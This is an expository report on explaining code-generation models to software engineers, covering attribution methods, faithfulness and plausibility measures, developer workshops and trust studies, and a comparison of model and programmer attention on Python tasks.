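# Explaining code-generation models to software engineers: purposes, methods and how explanations are evaluated

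## What it means to explain a code model, and how an explanation can be judged

A code-generation model is a language model that produces program code from a description, existing code or both. The text the user supplies, called the prompt, may be one English sentence, the first lines of an unfinished function, or a bug report with several source files. Some products run the model as a coding agent, a loop in which it reads files, runs tools and edits code over many steps. Eventually, a developer usually has to accept, correct or discard the code.

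The model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A function name such as `largest_even` may come to three tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the program is complete. If x stands for the prompt and y for the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

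p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Many tests of explanations compare p(y | x) before and after a change to x. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, so it can be small for a long program. A program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.13. For long outputs, working with logarithms or explaining one token at a time is often more practical.

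This computation does not produce a reason that a person could read. Here, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced a given output. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly define explainability as the degree to which a human observer can understand the reasons behind a model's decision.

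Explaining a code model differs from explaining what a piece of code does. Anybody can check a description such as "this loop keeps the even numbers" by reading or running the program, whether a model or a colleague wrote it. Finding out why a model wrote this program rather than another requires examining the model. *Position* (2025), an essay urging that coding systems justify the programs they write, contains an example that shows the difference. A program checks whether an uploaded file's name ends in .png but saves the file even when the check fails. A model labels the program safe, and an explanation method indicates that the model relied on the presence of the `if` statement. *Position* treats this justification as unfaithful because it does not fit what the program does. It may still be an accurate account of the model, which may have responded to the `if` and little else. The explanation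 would then show a developer why the model misjudged the program, which is often what someone tracing a fault needs.

### Kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The most direct way to obtain the scores is perturbation, which means changing or removing part of the input and seeing how the output changes. LIME, a widely used tool, generates many random variants of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. These methods work on any model that a person can query, but they may need hundreds or thousands of queries for one explanation.

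Gradients require less computation. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the output's probability would change if those numbers shifted very slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's weights. The result holds only for tiny shifts, but a person who reads "this word mattered" probably takes it to mean that the output would change if the word were removed.

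A network computes attention weights whenever it runs, to set how much information passes from each token to each other token, so they are readily available as an explanation. However, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) points out that a large weight at a word's position does not necessarily mean that the word itself had a large influence, because the network has usually mixed the tokens together by the time it applies the weights. In this report, "model attention" means the importance that some method assigns to each input token, and attention weights are only one way to compute it.

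Confidence displays show the probability a model assigned to its output, for instance by shading low-probability tokens. They point to code that may be wrong but don't explain why, so they count as explanations only in a loose sense.

Other researchers look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that correlate with some property of the code. They often use a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts a property such as the program's grammatical structure. A successful probe shows that the information was present in the network, but does not show that the network used it to write the output.

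The last kind of explanation is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model produces before or during its answer. It is by far the easiest kind to read, but it is also an output of the model being explained, and it may not describe the computation behind the code even when it is fluent. *From Black-Box to Glass-Box* (Le and Le, 2026), a survey of explanation methods across software engineering, gives "unverified faithfulness" as the key limitation of written reasoning.

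Any of these can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, for example by identifying the words in a prompt that led to a particular function call. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over many outputs, such as a tendency to rely on variable names. A developer looking at a single suggestion needs a local explanation, while someone choosing or repairing a model usually wants a global one. Local explanations can contribute to a global one if they cover a representative sample of cases.

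### Criteria for a good explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating two different properties of explanations. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their worst-case example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

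Below, plausibility means agreement with human judgement, since researchers mostly measure it by comparing an explanation with what people consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They also object to tests that use the correct answers, because an explanation should work equally well when the model is wrong. This second objection has some force for code, because a faithful explanation of a model's buggy output may well look odd, and a reviewer could mark it down for the very part that is useful.

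An explanation is useful if it improves what a developer does, such as finding a fault or deciding correctly whether to accept code. It can do this without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look better and make better decisions, yet the explanations are wholly unfaithful because the highlighted tokens had no part in the model's decision. A faithful explanation may also help nobody, for example an accurate list of influence scores for 4,000 tokens.

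An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs, and the same explanation when run twice on the same case. Jacovi and Goldberg treat instability as evidence of unfaithfulness, assuming that a model that makes similar decisions in two similar cases has reasoned similarly in both. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, extends the idea to pairs of models that behave alike. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, are especially prone to instability. Cao and colleagues describe one study that ran the same explanation technique 100 times on each of 500 cases and tested whether the rankings differed. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is good, since a method that highlighted the first three words of every prompt would be perfectly stable.

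These properties are matters of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for any method researchers can find an input on which it misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask them to report how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs, instead of publishing more counterexamples.

### Measuring faithfulness and agreement

A faithful explanation ought to predict what happens when the input changes. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into a pair of measures that researchers still use. Let r be the explanation, in the form of a set of tokens that a method has picked out as important. Then:

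comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when the highlighted tokens are removed. A high score is good because it means the model depended on those tokens. A negative score means the model gave the output a higher probability without the tokens that were supposed to explain it. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted tokens remain, so a low score is good and, despite the name, a high score means the tokens were insufficient. The literature calls a small set of tokens that preserves the prediction a rationale.

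Many methods score every token rather than selecting some, so the evaluator must decide how many of the top-scoring tokens count as r. DeYoung and colleagues repeated the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the results. They designed the measures for classifiers, where y is one of a few labels. In code generation, y is a particular string of text, and its probability can fall just because the model now assigns more probability to an equivalent program with a different variable name.

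For agreement with human judgement a common measure is Jaccard similarity. Take the set of tokens that the method highlighted and the set that a person marked, and divide the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between the words a method highlights and the words a person marks runs from 0, when no words overlap, to 1, when the two sets are identical. If the method highlights "largest" and "number" and the person marks "largest" and "even", they share one of three distinct words, so the similarity is one third.

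The following example and the figures in the table are invented to show how much the measures can disagree. A model receives the prompt "Return the largest even number in the list" and writes a correct program, with p(y | x) = 0.80. A programmer marks "largest" and "even" as the words that matter. One attribution method highlights the same two words, while another highlights "Return" and "list".

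| Highlighted words | Jaccard similarity with the programmer's marks | Probability of y without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability of y from these words alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest, even | 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Return, list | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The highlighting of "largest, even" is plausible but unfaithful, because the model writes the same program with almost the same probability when those words are removed. The highlighting of "Return, list" is faithful, though any programmer would find it absurd. It also reveals a defect in the model, which seems to produce this program whenever a prompt asks it to return something from a list. A user who asks for the smallest odd number may well get the largest even one. An evaluator who judged the explanations by agreement alone would choose the first and miss this defect.

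Real data can show a similar split. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven collections of English text in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. On all seven, removing the words that LIME ranked highest weakened the prediction more than removing those that attention weights ranked highest. Yet on five of the seven, attention weights agreed better with the human marks than LIME did. The most striking case, a set of articles about clinical trials, is weak evidence because the underlying model was poor at that task. There, on a scale from 0 to 1, attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement, against 0.014 for both LIME and random scores, but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for words chosen at random. On movie reviews, where the model was good, the differences were smaller but in the same direction: attention scored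 higher than LIME on agreement (0.417 against 0.280) and lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested three language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They checked case by case whether overlap with human marks correlated with their own measure of faithfulness. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 cases per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but figures like these still don't justify using agreement with human marks as a stand-in for faithfulness.

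### The objection that the test inputs are unnatural

The invented example has a flaw. Removing "largest" and "even" from the prompt leaves "Return the number in the list", which is ordinary English, but removing "Return" and "list" leaves "the largest even number in the", which is a fragment. The fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.15 may mean that the model depended on the missing words, or only that it handles broken sentences poorly.

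The main objection to perturbation tests is that an input with pieces removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) stated the objection in the form that later work uses: without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. The paper's remedy is to remove the supposedly important parts from the training data as well, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy still falls. This procedure takes a lot of compute, and it evaluates large sets of explanations, not single ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that its scores have a persistent bias connected with how blurred an attribution is.

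Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agreed with the objection but thought the usual argument for it too weak. They replied that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have responded differently, but that would be another model. In their view, the problem is that the scores reflect things nobody expects them to reflect. People take an explanation to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence. But the model has not learned how to respond to inputs unlike its training data, so its response depends heavily on its random initialization and its designers' choices. In their example, a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words is tested by replacing the word with a blank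 marker that never appeared in its training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's untrained response to that marker.

Their remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each input with most of its tokens removed at random. In six text classification tasks, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have included changes of that type. Perturbation methods usually fail the training requirement. Gradients fail the prediction requirement, because sensitivity to tiny shifts does not match the effects of the larger changes that people have in mind. Most users of code models cannot meet this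 definition, because a developer who works with a commercial model cannot retrain it, and an explanation of a retrained copy is not quite an explanation of the model in use.

Basu and Chakraborty change the test rather than the model. They compare each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and report how often the explanation does better. They also alter the input in two ways, either deleting the other tokens or replacing them with tokens from other examples so that the text keeps its length. A result is more credible if the two procedures agree, but they often disagreed in tests of seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. On one task, the attention weights of a Llama 3.2 model beat random tokens 86.4 per cent of the time under deletion but 42.6 per cent under replacement, so the same explanation was clearly faithful by one procedure and worse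 than chance by the other. Changing the procedure moved only 5 of 28 comparisons across their threshold for positive evidence. Under deletion, however, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens, which would not be visible from the raw drop in probability alone.

These tests covered sentiment, inference and topic classification, not code. There is no obvious reason why missing pieces should matter less in code. A sentence is usually still readable without one of its words, but a program with a missing bracket does not compile, and few such programs appear among the finished ones in a code model's training data.

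*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a further problem with using removal tests on large language models. The tests assume that the output depends on individual parts of the input, but a large model may answer from knowledge stored in its weights. Removing words then changes little, and no highlighting of the prompt can fully explain the output. The model may also respond differently to mangled text, for instance by refusing the request. Redundancy causes a similar problem. If a prompt contains both the sentence "return the largest even number" and a function named `largest_even`, removing either one may change nothing because the other carries the same information. The test would then wrongly suggest that the model ignored both.

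A comprehensiveness score is weak evidence on its own, but it is much stronger evidence when randomly chosen tokens score clearly lower and a second way of altering the input gives the same ranking.

### How software engineering researchers have evaluated explanations

The review by Cao and colleagues shows how often the field has run tests of any kind. They searched seven databases and went through selected conferences and journals by hand, found 92,783 records, and kept 108 studies from 2012 to 2024. These studies mainly concern models that label existing code, and few concern models that write programs. Defect prediction, vulnerability detection and the detection of malware or anomalies make up about 42 per cent of the collection, while program synthesis accounts for seven papers.

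About 34 per cent of the techniques were ready-made tools from general research on explanation, such as LIME, which most often worked by perturbation. Another 23 per cent were models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, which researchers used either to replace a complex model or to approximate it. About 20 per cent drew on domain knowledge, for example by predicting the type of a vulnerability as well as whether the code is vulnerable. Attention accounted for 10 per cent, and the remaining 13 per cent were methods built for one task or one kind of network.

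Of the 108 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, 34 (31.5 per cent) supported their explanations only with anecdotal evidence or a user study. Another 26 (24.1 per cent) used only quantitative measures, and 17 (15.7 per cent) used both. For the other 31 (28.7 per cent), the reviewers recorded no applicable evaluation. Nearly 60 per cent of the papers compared their method with no baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether a simpler method, or a random one, would have done as well. The 43 papers with quantitative results used more than 30 different measures. Cao and colleagues conclude that the field has no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and that researchers often relied on a few specific properties or on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

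The review lists the main measures, meaning those that at least two papers used. By a rough count, it cites eight papers under "correctness", its term for faithfulness to the model, and twenty under "coherence", the fit between an explanation and existing knowledge or beliefs. Coherence also includes measures such as word overlap with a reference description, so it is only loosely related to agreement with human marks. Still, the difference suggests that researchers have more often checked whether explanations look right than whether they are true of the model. The review conflates the two in one place, where it reports that models of code and human programmers attend to different things and takes this as a sign of unfaithfulness. On Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, such a mismatch bears only on plausibility, because the model may really have used tokens that no programmer would look at.

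Two other surveys reached similar conclusions. Le and Le examined 59 studies from a search in January 2026 and checked whether each had validated faithfulness with a causal test. None had done so fully, 16 had done so in part, and 43 had not. Only 4 of the 37 studies of language models reached the partial grade, compared with 12 of the 22 studies of other models. Some of this difference may arise because explanations from language models tend to be written justifications, and deleting tokens is not an obvious way to test those. *A systematic review of explainable AI methods for transformers in software engineering* (2024), which covers 32 studies, also found no standard measures.

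*How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (Roy, Roy and Roy, 2026), from the EASE conference in June 2026, stands out for applying these measures systematically. It proposes an attribution method called CoScoreX, which scores each token by combining information from similar pieces of code with information from examples of the opposite class. For code that a vulnerability detector flags as vulnerable, for example, the opposite class would be safe code. Roy, Roy and Roy compared CoScoreX with six established explainers on four models, judging all seven by comprehensiveness and sufficiency and testing statistically whether the differences were consistent. CoScoreX was competitive and stable, and did best on sufficiency, where it picked out small sets of tokens that preserved the prediction.

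The study concerns models like CodeBERT, which are far smaller than the systems behind the coding agents of late 2026. Its method uses an opposite class, so it requires a task with labels. A program written from a prompt has no opposite class, so the method would need some substitute to explain generated code. The study also evaluated explanations only with fidelity measures, so it does not show whether CoScoreX helps programmers find faults faster. Roy and colleagues list the limited scope of masking-based measures among the study's weaknesses. This may matter less for CodeBERT than for a model that writes code, because CodeBERT was trained partly by filling in masked tokens and has therefore seen many inputs with gaps. A model trained only to continue text from left to right has not seen such inputs, and Basu and Chakraborty gave up masking for models of that kind because it produced degenerate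 outputs.

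## What 43 software engineers wanted to know about code models

For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) ran nine workshops in which 43 software engineers looked at real output from code models and wrote down what they would want to know. The researchers counted as explanation anything that helps users understand a system well enough to reach their goals, so their findings cover documentation and settings as well as the reasons behind one output.

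All 43 participants worked for one large international technology company, and 40 had experience with AI in their jobs. "Software engineers" is a loose description, since only 17 had that role. Most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects.

### How the workshops ran

In scenario-based design, researchers write a short story about a person using a system, and participants respond to it. The method suits new technology because it requires neither a finished product nor experience with one. In this study, the story was about Alex, a software engineer whose team has just received an AI system. Three workshops covered turning natural language into code, three covered translating code between programming languages, and three covered autocompletion, where the model continues from comments and existing code.

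For translation, participants saw a Java program that converts integers to Roman numerals and a Python version produced by the translation model TransCoder. The facilitator pointed out a subtle bug in the Python. The other workshops used GitHub Copilot and a problem about counting prime numbers. One of the study's design sketches shows a possible error in such output, where the comment at the top of the program asks for a count of primes but the code only checks whether a single number is prime.

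The facilitator asked participants to put themselves in Alex's place and gave them seven minutes to post questions on a shared online board. The participants then grouped similar questions, discussed their reasons, and each cast up to three votes for the most important. Afterwards, two researchers sorted the questions into categories, mostly taken from studies of other kinds of AI system, and added new categories for questions that didn't fit. They agreed on 66 of 71 items in a reliability check, and one of them sorted the rest.

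### What the engineers asked

The eleven categories appear below from most to least frequent, with paraphrased examples. Sun and colleagues report a percentage only for questions about input, which made up about 16 per cent.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | How specific must a request be to get good code? |
| Output | Will the Python be idiomatic or a literal copy of the Java? |
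| How the model works in general | Does it write new code or take it from websites? |
| Performance | How confident is the model in its solution? |
| How to get better output | How can Alex get more efficient code? |
| Control | Can Alex choose which packages the code uses? |
| Why, or why not | Why didn't this input work? |
| Training data | Where did the training code come from? |
| System requirements and impact | Can Alex use the system on a closed-source project? |
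| Limitations | Which situations does the model not cover? |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? |

Attribution methods address "why" questions, which ranked only seventh. Participants tended to ask them when an output looked surprising or suspicious. Sun and colleagues conclude that research on explaining generative models, which focused on internal representations, did not match what users needed. But the ranking may partly reflect how new the tools were. People who have seen only one output from a new system naturally ask what it can do, and they might ask "why" more often after a month of puzzling failures.

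The study gives no separate counts for each use, so only the quoted questions show how the uses differed. In the translation workshops, people asked what would carry over from one language to another, such as how the system would handle Java's typing rules in Python. Those working on autocompletion asked how to prepare the surrounding code, such as whether to write small functions with clear names or long documentation for complex ones. In the natural language workshops, people asked about wording, such as whether Alex could describe the whole problem in one sentence or had to break it into pieces. These differences make sense because a program to be translated already specifies the desired behaviour almost completely, while an English request leaves much of it unspecified. But each use had only three workshops, and the facilitator's remark about the bug may have influenced the translation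 groups.

### Four proposed features

In the second half of each workshop, participants discussed sketches of four features. The first was documentation for the model, which the researchers left mostly blank so that participants could say what belonged in it. Participants most often asked for tutorials and examples of inputs with their outputs. They also wanted measures of the generated code, such as its efficiency, and information about the licence terms for using it.

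Another sketch put a wavy underline beneath lines of code the model was uncertain about. Participants thought this would draw attention to possible faults, but they wanted to know why the model was uncertain and what alternatives it had considered. Some wanted to run just the doubtful lines, or to have the system ask them a question. Later experiments tested whether such marks help programmers.

The attention display let users select part of the output and see which earlier tokens had large attention weights. Participants expected it to help them understand the model and revise their input. One said, "It's what trains me as the user to use the AI better". Several suggested improvements, such as selecting whole lines or functions instead of short spans, and adding an explanation in words. The expected benefit depends on faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted tokens really influenced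 the output, because editing a token that had little influence wastes effort. Attention weights did poorly on faithfulness in tests by DeYoung and colleagues. Nobody in the workshops used the display to revise a prompt and see whether the code improved.

The last feature, social transparency, would show how colleagues use the same system. It drew 111 responses, including requests to see colleagues' similar tasks, the errors they had run into and how they had tested the model. Some participants wanted to know at all times whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code. Knowing this could affect how carefully someone reviews the code, although it doesn't explain the model's output.

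### Four purposes and what would count as success

Sun and colleagues sorted the questions by subject. Many of the questions can also be sorted by what a developer would do with the answers. This gives four purposes, and each needs its own test.

One purpose of an explanation is to help developers find out why an output is wrong. The prime-number program tests one number when it should count many. The developer may need to find that fault and may also want to know why the model made it. Perhaps the word "prime" influenced the output and "counts" had no effect. The explanation succeeds if developers who have it find the cause more often or sooner than developers who have only the same code and tests, and if their fix works. If running the program reveals the fault just as quickly, the explanation hasn't helped with the repair.

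A developer may also want to decide how far to trust an output. Success means accepting more correct outputs, fewer faulty ones, or both, without getting worse at either. Developers have to make this decision anew for each output. In interviews with 17 developers, *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) found that their trust varied with the context of use, and that existing tools gave them no efficient way to judge whether to trust the tool.

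Helping someone review code before it is merged is a separate purpose for explanations, because the reviewer may not have written the prompt and has to be able to defend the approval. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing changes written by people and by AI. About 61 per cent reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes. If some uncertainty remained, 44 per cent would block an AI-written change, while 19 per cent would block a human-written one. An explanation helps if reviewers stop more defective changes without blocking more sound ones, or if they reach equally good decisions in less time. A fluent summary may not be enough for this. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that assistants often explain what code does without explaining why it suits the project or what alternatives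 they considered.

The fourth purpose, improving the prompt, is the simplest to test. An explanation succeeds if the developer's next prompt produces a better program, or if the developer needs fewer attempts than when rewording without help. Agreement with human judgement matters little here. If a model responds mainly to "Return" and "list", a user needs to know that, however absurd it looks. The effort of learning to phrase requests also matters. One workshop participant asked how mastering this would differ from learning a programming language.

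The same explanation may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a list of influential words could help someone rewrite a prompt but would give a reviewer no evidence that the code is correct.

### Why more trust is not the goal

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, describes the problem as a failure to rely on automation appropriately. In code review, over-reliance means approving plausible code without enough scrutiny, and under-reliance means rejecting useful code despite sufficient evidence. The aim is therefore trust that matches how reliable the system is in each situation.

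Even an overall accuracy score can hide a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, a developer accepts 60 of the correct suggestions and 8 of the faulty ones. With explanations, the developer accepts 76 correct and 16 faulty ones. Trust has gone up, and right decisions have risen from 72 to 80. But the developer now accepts twice as many faulty programs and is worse at telling good code from bad, since the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a faulty program does, so an evaluation should report acceptance of correct and faulty output separately.

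Reported trust can also differ from behaviour. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants judged code changes with recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Sometimes they saw only "accept" or "reject", sometimes also the model's reasons, and sometimes the reasons plus detailed explanations linked to highlighted code.

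| What participants saw | Reported trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

The fullest explanations received the most trust but not the most agreement, although the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly on either measure after correction for multiple comparisons. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so agreeing was always correct by the study's standard. The experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations help people catch bad advice.

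Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did include bad output in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 programmers assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition does not hold. The programmers recognized 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, comments describing the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5) and less accurate than with an exact comment. These comments described what the code checked, not why a model had written it, but the result still shows how an explanation can make people feel that they understand something without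 helping them judge it.

### From completing code to acting as agents

The workshops could show what people said they wanted, but not whether getting it would help them. The workshops were also about tools that returned a piece of code in answer to one request. An explanation of a coding agent also has to cover the steps it takes before it produces its final text.

Dong, Sampath and colleagues studied what users at one large technology company expected of coding agents (*From Correctness to Collaboration*, 2025). They analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers had written for a coding agent, interviewed 15 experienced engineers, and examined 488 prompts to a prototyping tool. They derived 15 desired behaviours from the instruction files and grouped them under four headings: following standards, ensuring code quality, solving problems effectively and collaborating with the user.

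Several wishes from the 2022 workshops reappear. Engineers wanted control over how the system works, which the instruction files help provide. They cared about qualities of code beyond correctness and wanted to see alternatives with their trade-offs. They also wanted the agent to ask when a request was unclear. One file told the agent to offer two to four suggested answers with each question, much like the "did you mean" options that a workshop participant had proposed for uncertain code.

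Other expectations make sense only for a system that acts. Engineers told the agent to study the project before changing anything, work in small steps, run tests before handing over its work, and leave unrelated code alone. They also wanted it to remember corrections so they would not have to repeat them.

People still commonly wanted explanations. Interviewees expected agents to give reasons for their changes, and some instruction files required the agent to state the reasoning behind a revised plan. Requests for explanations were more prominent among users of the prototyping tool, some of whom had little coding experience and wanted to learn. In the 2022 workshops, less experienced participants had generally asked fewer questions, perhaps because they found it hard to say what they needed to know. It may be easier to ask during a conversation about one's own project.

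Questions on a board and instructions to an agent are different kinds of evidence, so the two studies do not measure a change over time. Engineers write instructions for what they feel they need to demand, so an instruction file might leave out behaviour that the agent already showed reliably.

Later studies of developers elsewhere found similar concerns. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), the wishes of 860 Microsoft developers mostly concerned verifying code. The engineers interviewed by Catalan, Dizon and Monderin (2026) in *Useful but Unwieldy* valued seeing an agent's reasoning. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 per cent mentioned reliability and 35 per cent being able to see what the agent does and why. Yet only 20 per cent of all respondents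 said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

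## Comparing what models attend to with what programmers attend to

The engineers in Sun and colleagues' workshops expected to learn from seeing which words had influenced a model. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, were the first to study whether programmers would pick the same words that influence a model when it generates code. They expected a good model to rely on the words in a task description that a programmer would consider essential, rather than on prepositions and punctuation.

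### How the study measured human attention

The study used 1,138 short Python tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP, two public collections that include tests for each program. Two of the authors, both with more than five years of Python experience, marked the words they considered important for solving each task. After the first 20 tasks, they compared their choices and settled on four kinds of word to mark: data types such as "string", operations such as "sort", conditions such as a phrase after "if", and properties such as "all" or "first". They marked the remaining tasks separately and resolved their differences by discussion.

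Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.68 on the first 20 tasks, 0.72 on the rest of HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP. A third author then marked the HumanEval tasks independently. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two people, was 0.64.

This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but all three labellers were colleagues, and the two who marked most of the tasks had worked out the scheme together, so other programmers might choose differently. The labellers also marked what they judged important on reflection, which may differ from what they use while programming. Descriptions averaged 29.6 words, of which the labellers marked 7. Properties made up 45 per cent of the marked words, and data types only 3 per cent.

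### Twelve ways to measure model attention

Kou and colleagues computed model attention in twelve ways, six of which used attention weights. A model processes text in layers, each of which computes several sets of weights, and researchers do not agree on how to combine them. The six methods added up the weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code.

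The study computed two gradient-based scores, again for both the reading stage and the writing stage, which gave four methods. Saliency uses the gradient for each token as its score, while Input×Gradient multiplies that gradient by the numbers that represent the token.

The other two were perturbation methods. SHAP deletes different combinations of tokens and estimates a Shapley value for each token from the changes in the output. BERT masking replaces one token at a time with the most likely word for that position, as predicted by BERT, a small language model that can fill in gaps. The code model then writes the program again, and the token is considered more important the less the new program resembles the old one. BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, measures the resemblance.

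BERT masking usually leaves a readable sentence, which partly answers the objection that perturbation tests use unnatural inputs. But it probably favours the words that people mark. BERT can often restore a predictable word such as "of" exactly, which leaves the prompt unchanged and gives "of" a low score whichever code model is being studied. People rarely mark such words either, so some of the agreement may come from BERT rather than the code model.

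Kou and colleagues applied these methods to six models. Only the two perturbation methods could be used on GPT-4, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's attention weights or gradients.

### Measuring the agreement

To compare the methods' scores with the programmers' marks, the study took the K tokens with the highest scores, with K set to 5, 10 or 20. Precision is the share of these tokens that the programmers had also marked, and recall is the share of the programmers' marks that the K tokens include. F1 combines the two:

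F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study also used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of tokens that only the person or only the method picked. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same number of picks were made at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

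Suppose a programmer marks 7 of the 30 words in a description, and a method picks 10, including 4 of those 7. Precision is 40 per cent, recall is 57 per cent and F1 is 47 per cent. The programmer and the method disagree on 9 of the 30 words, so Dₒ is 0.30. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is about 0.41, so alpha (1 − Dₒ/Dₑ) is about 0.27.

The choice of K limits how high alpha can go. A method that has to pick 20 of the 30 words will pick at least 13 that the programmer didn't mark, so its alpha can't exceed about 0.14 even if it finds all seven marked words. With 5 or 10 picks, the highest possible alpha is between 0.75 and 0.80.

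### Low agreement, with no clear link to ability

Under BERT masking, alpha stayed below 0.3 and F1 below 0.6 for every model and every K. Kou and colleagues conclude that models' attention is consistently misaligned with programmers' attention, and that the models do not reason about programming tasks as people do. They also report that alpha fell sharply between K = 10 and K = 20, but the limit on alpha could explain much of this.

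In the study, CodeParrot, the weakest model, solved 3.58 per cent of the tasks and reached an alpha of 0.48 with last-layer attention weights from the reading stage, at K = 10. GPT-4, the strongest, solved 67 per cent and reached an alpha of 0.04 with BERT masking, at K = 5. The two alphas come from different methods and different values of K, so they don't establish that better models attend less like people. The following table compares the models under the same methods, all at K = 10.

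| Model | Tasks solved | α, BERT masking | α, SHAP | α, Input×Gradient (writing) | α, last-layer attention weights (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 | not available | not available |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
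| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

No column rises or falls steadily with the models' ability. CodeGen solved more than six times as many tasks as CodeParrot, yet their scores under BERT masking and SHAP are almost the same. CodeParrot scores much higher on gradients and attention weights, although it solved only about one task in 28. Relying on the same words as programmers is evidently not enough to write a correct program.

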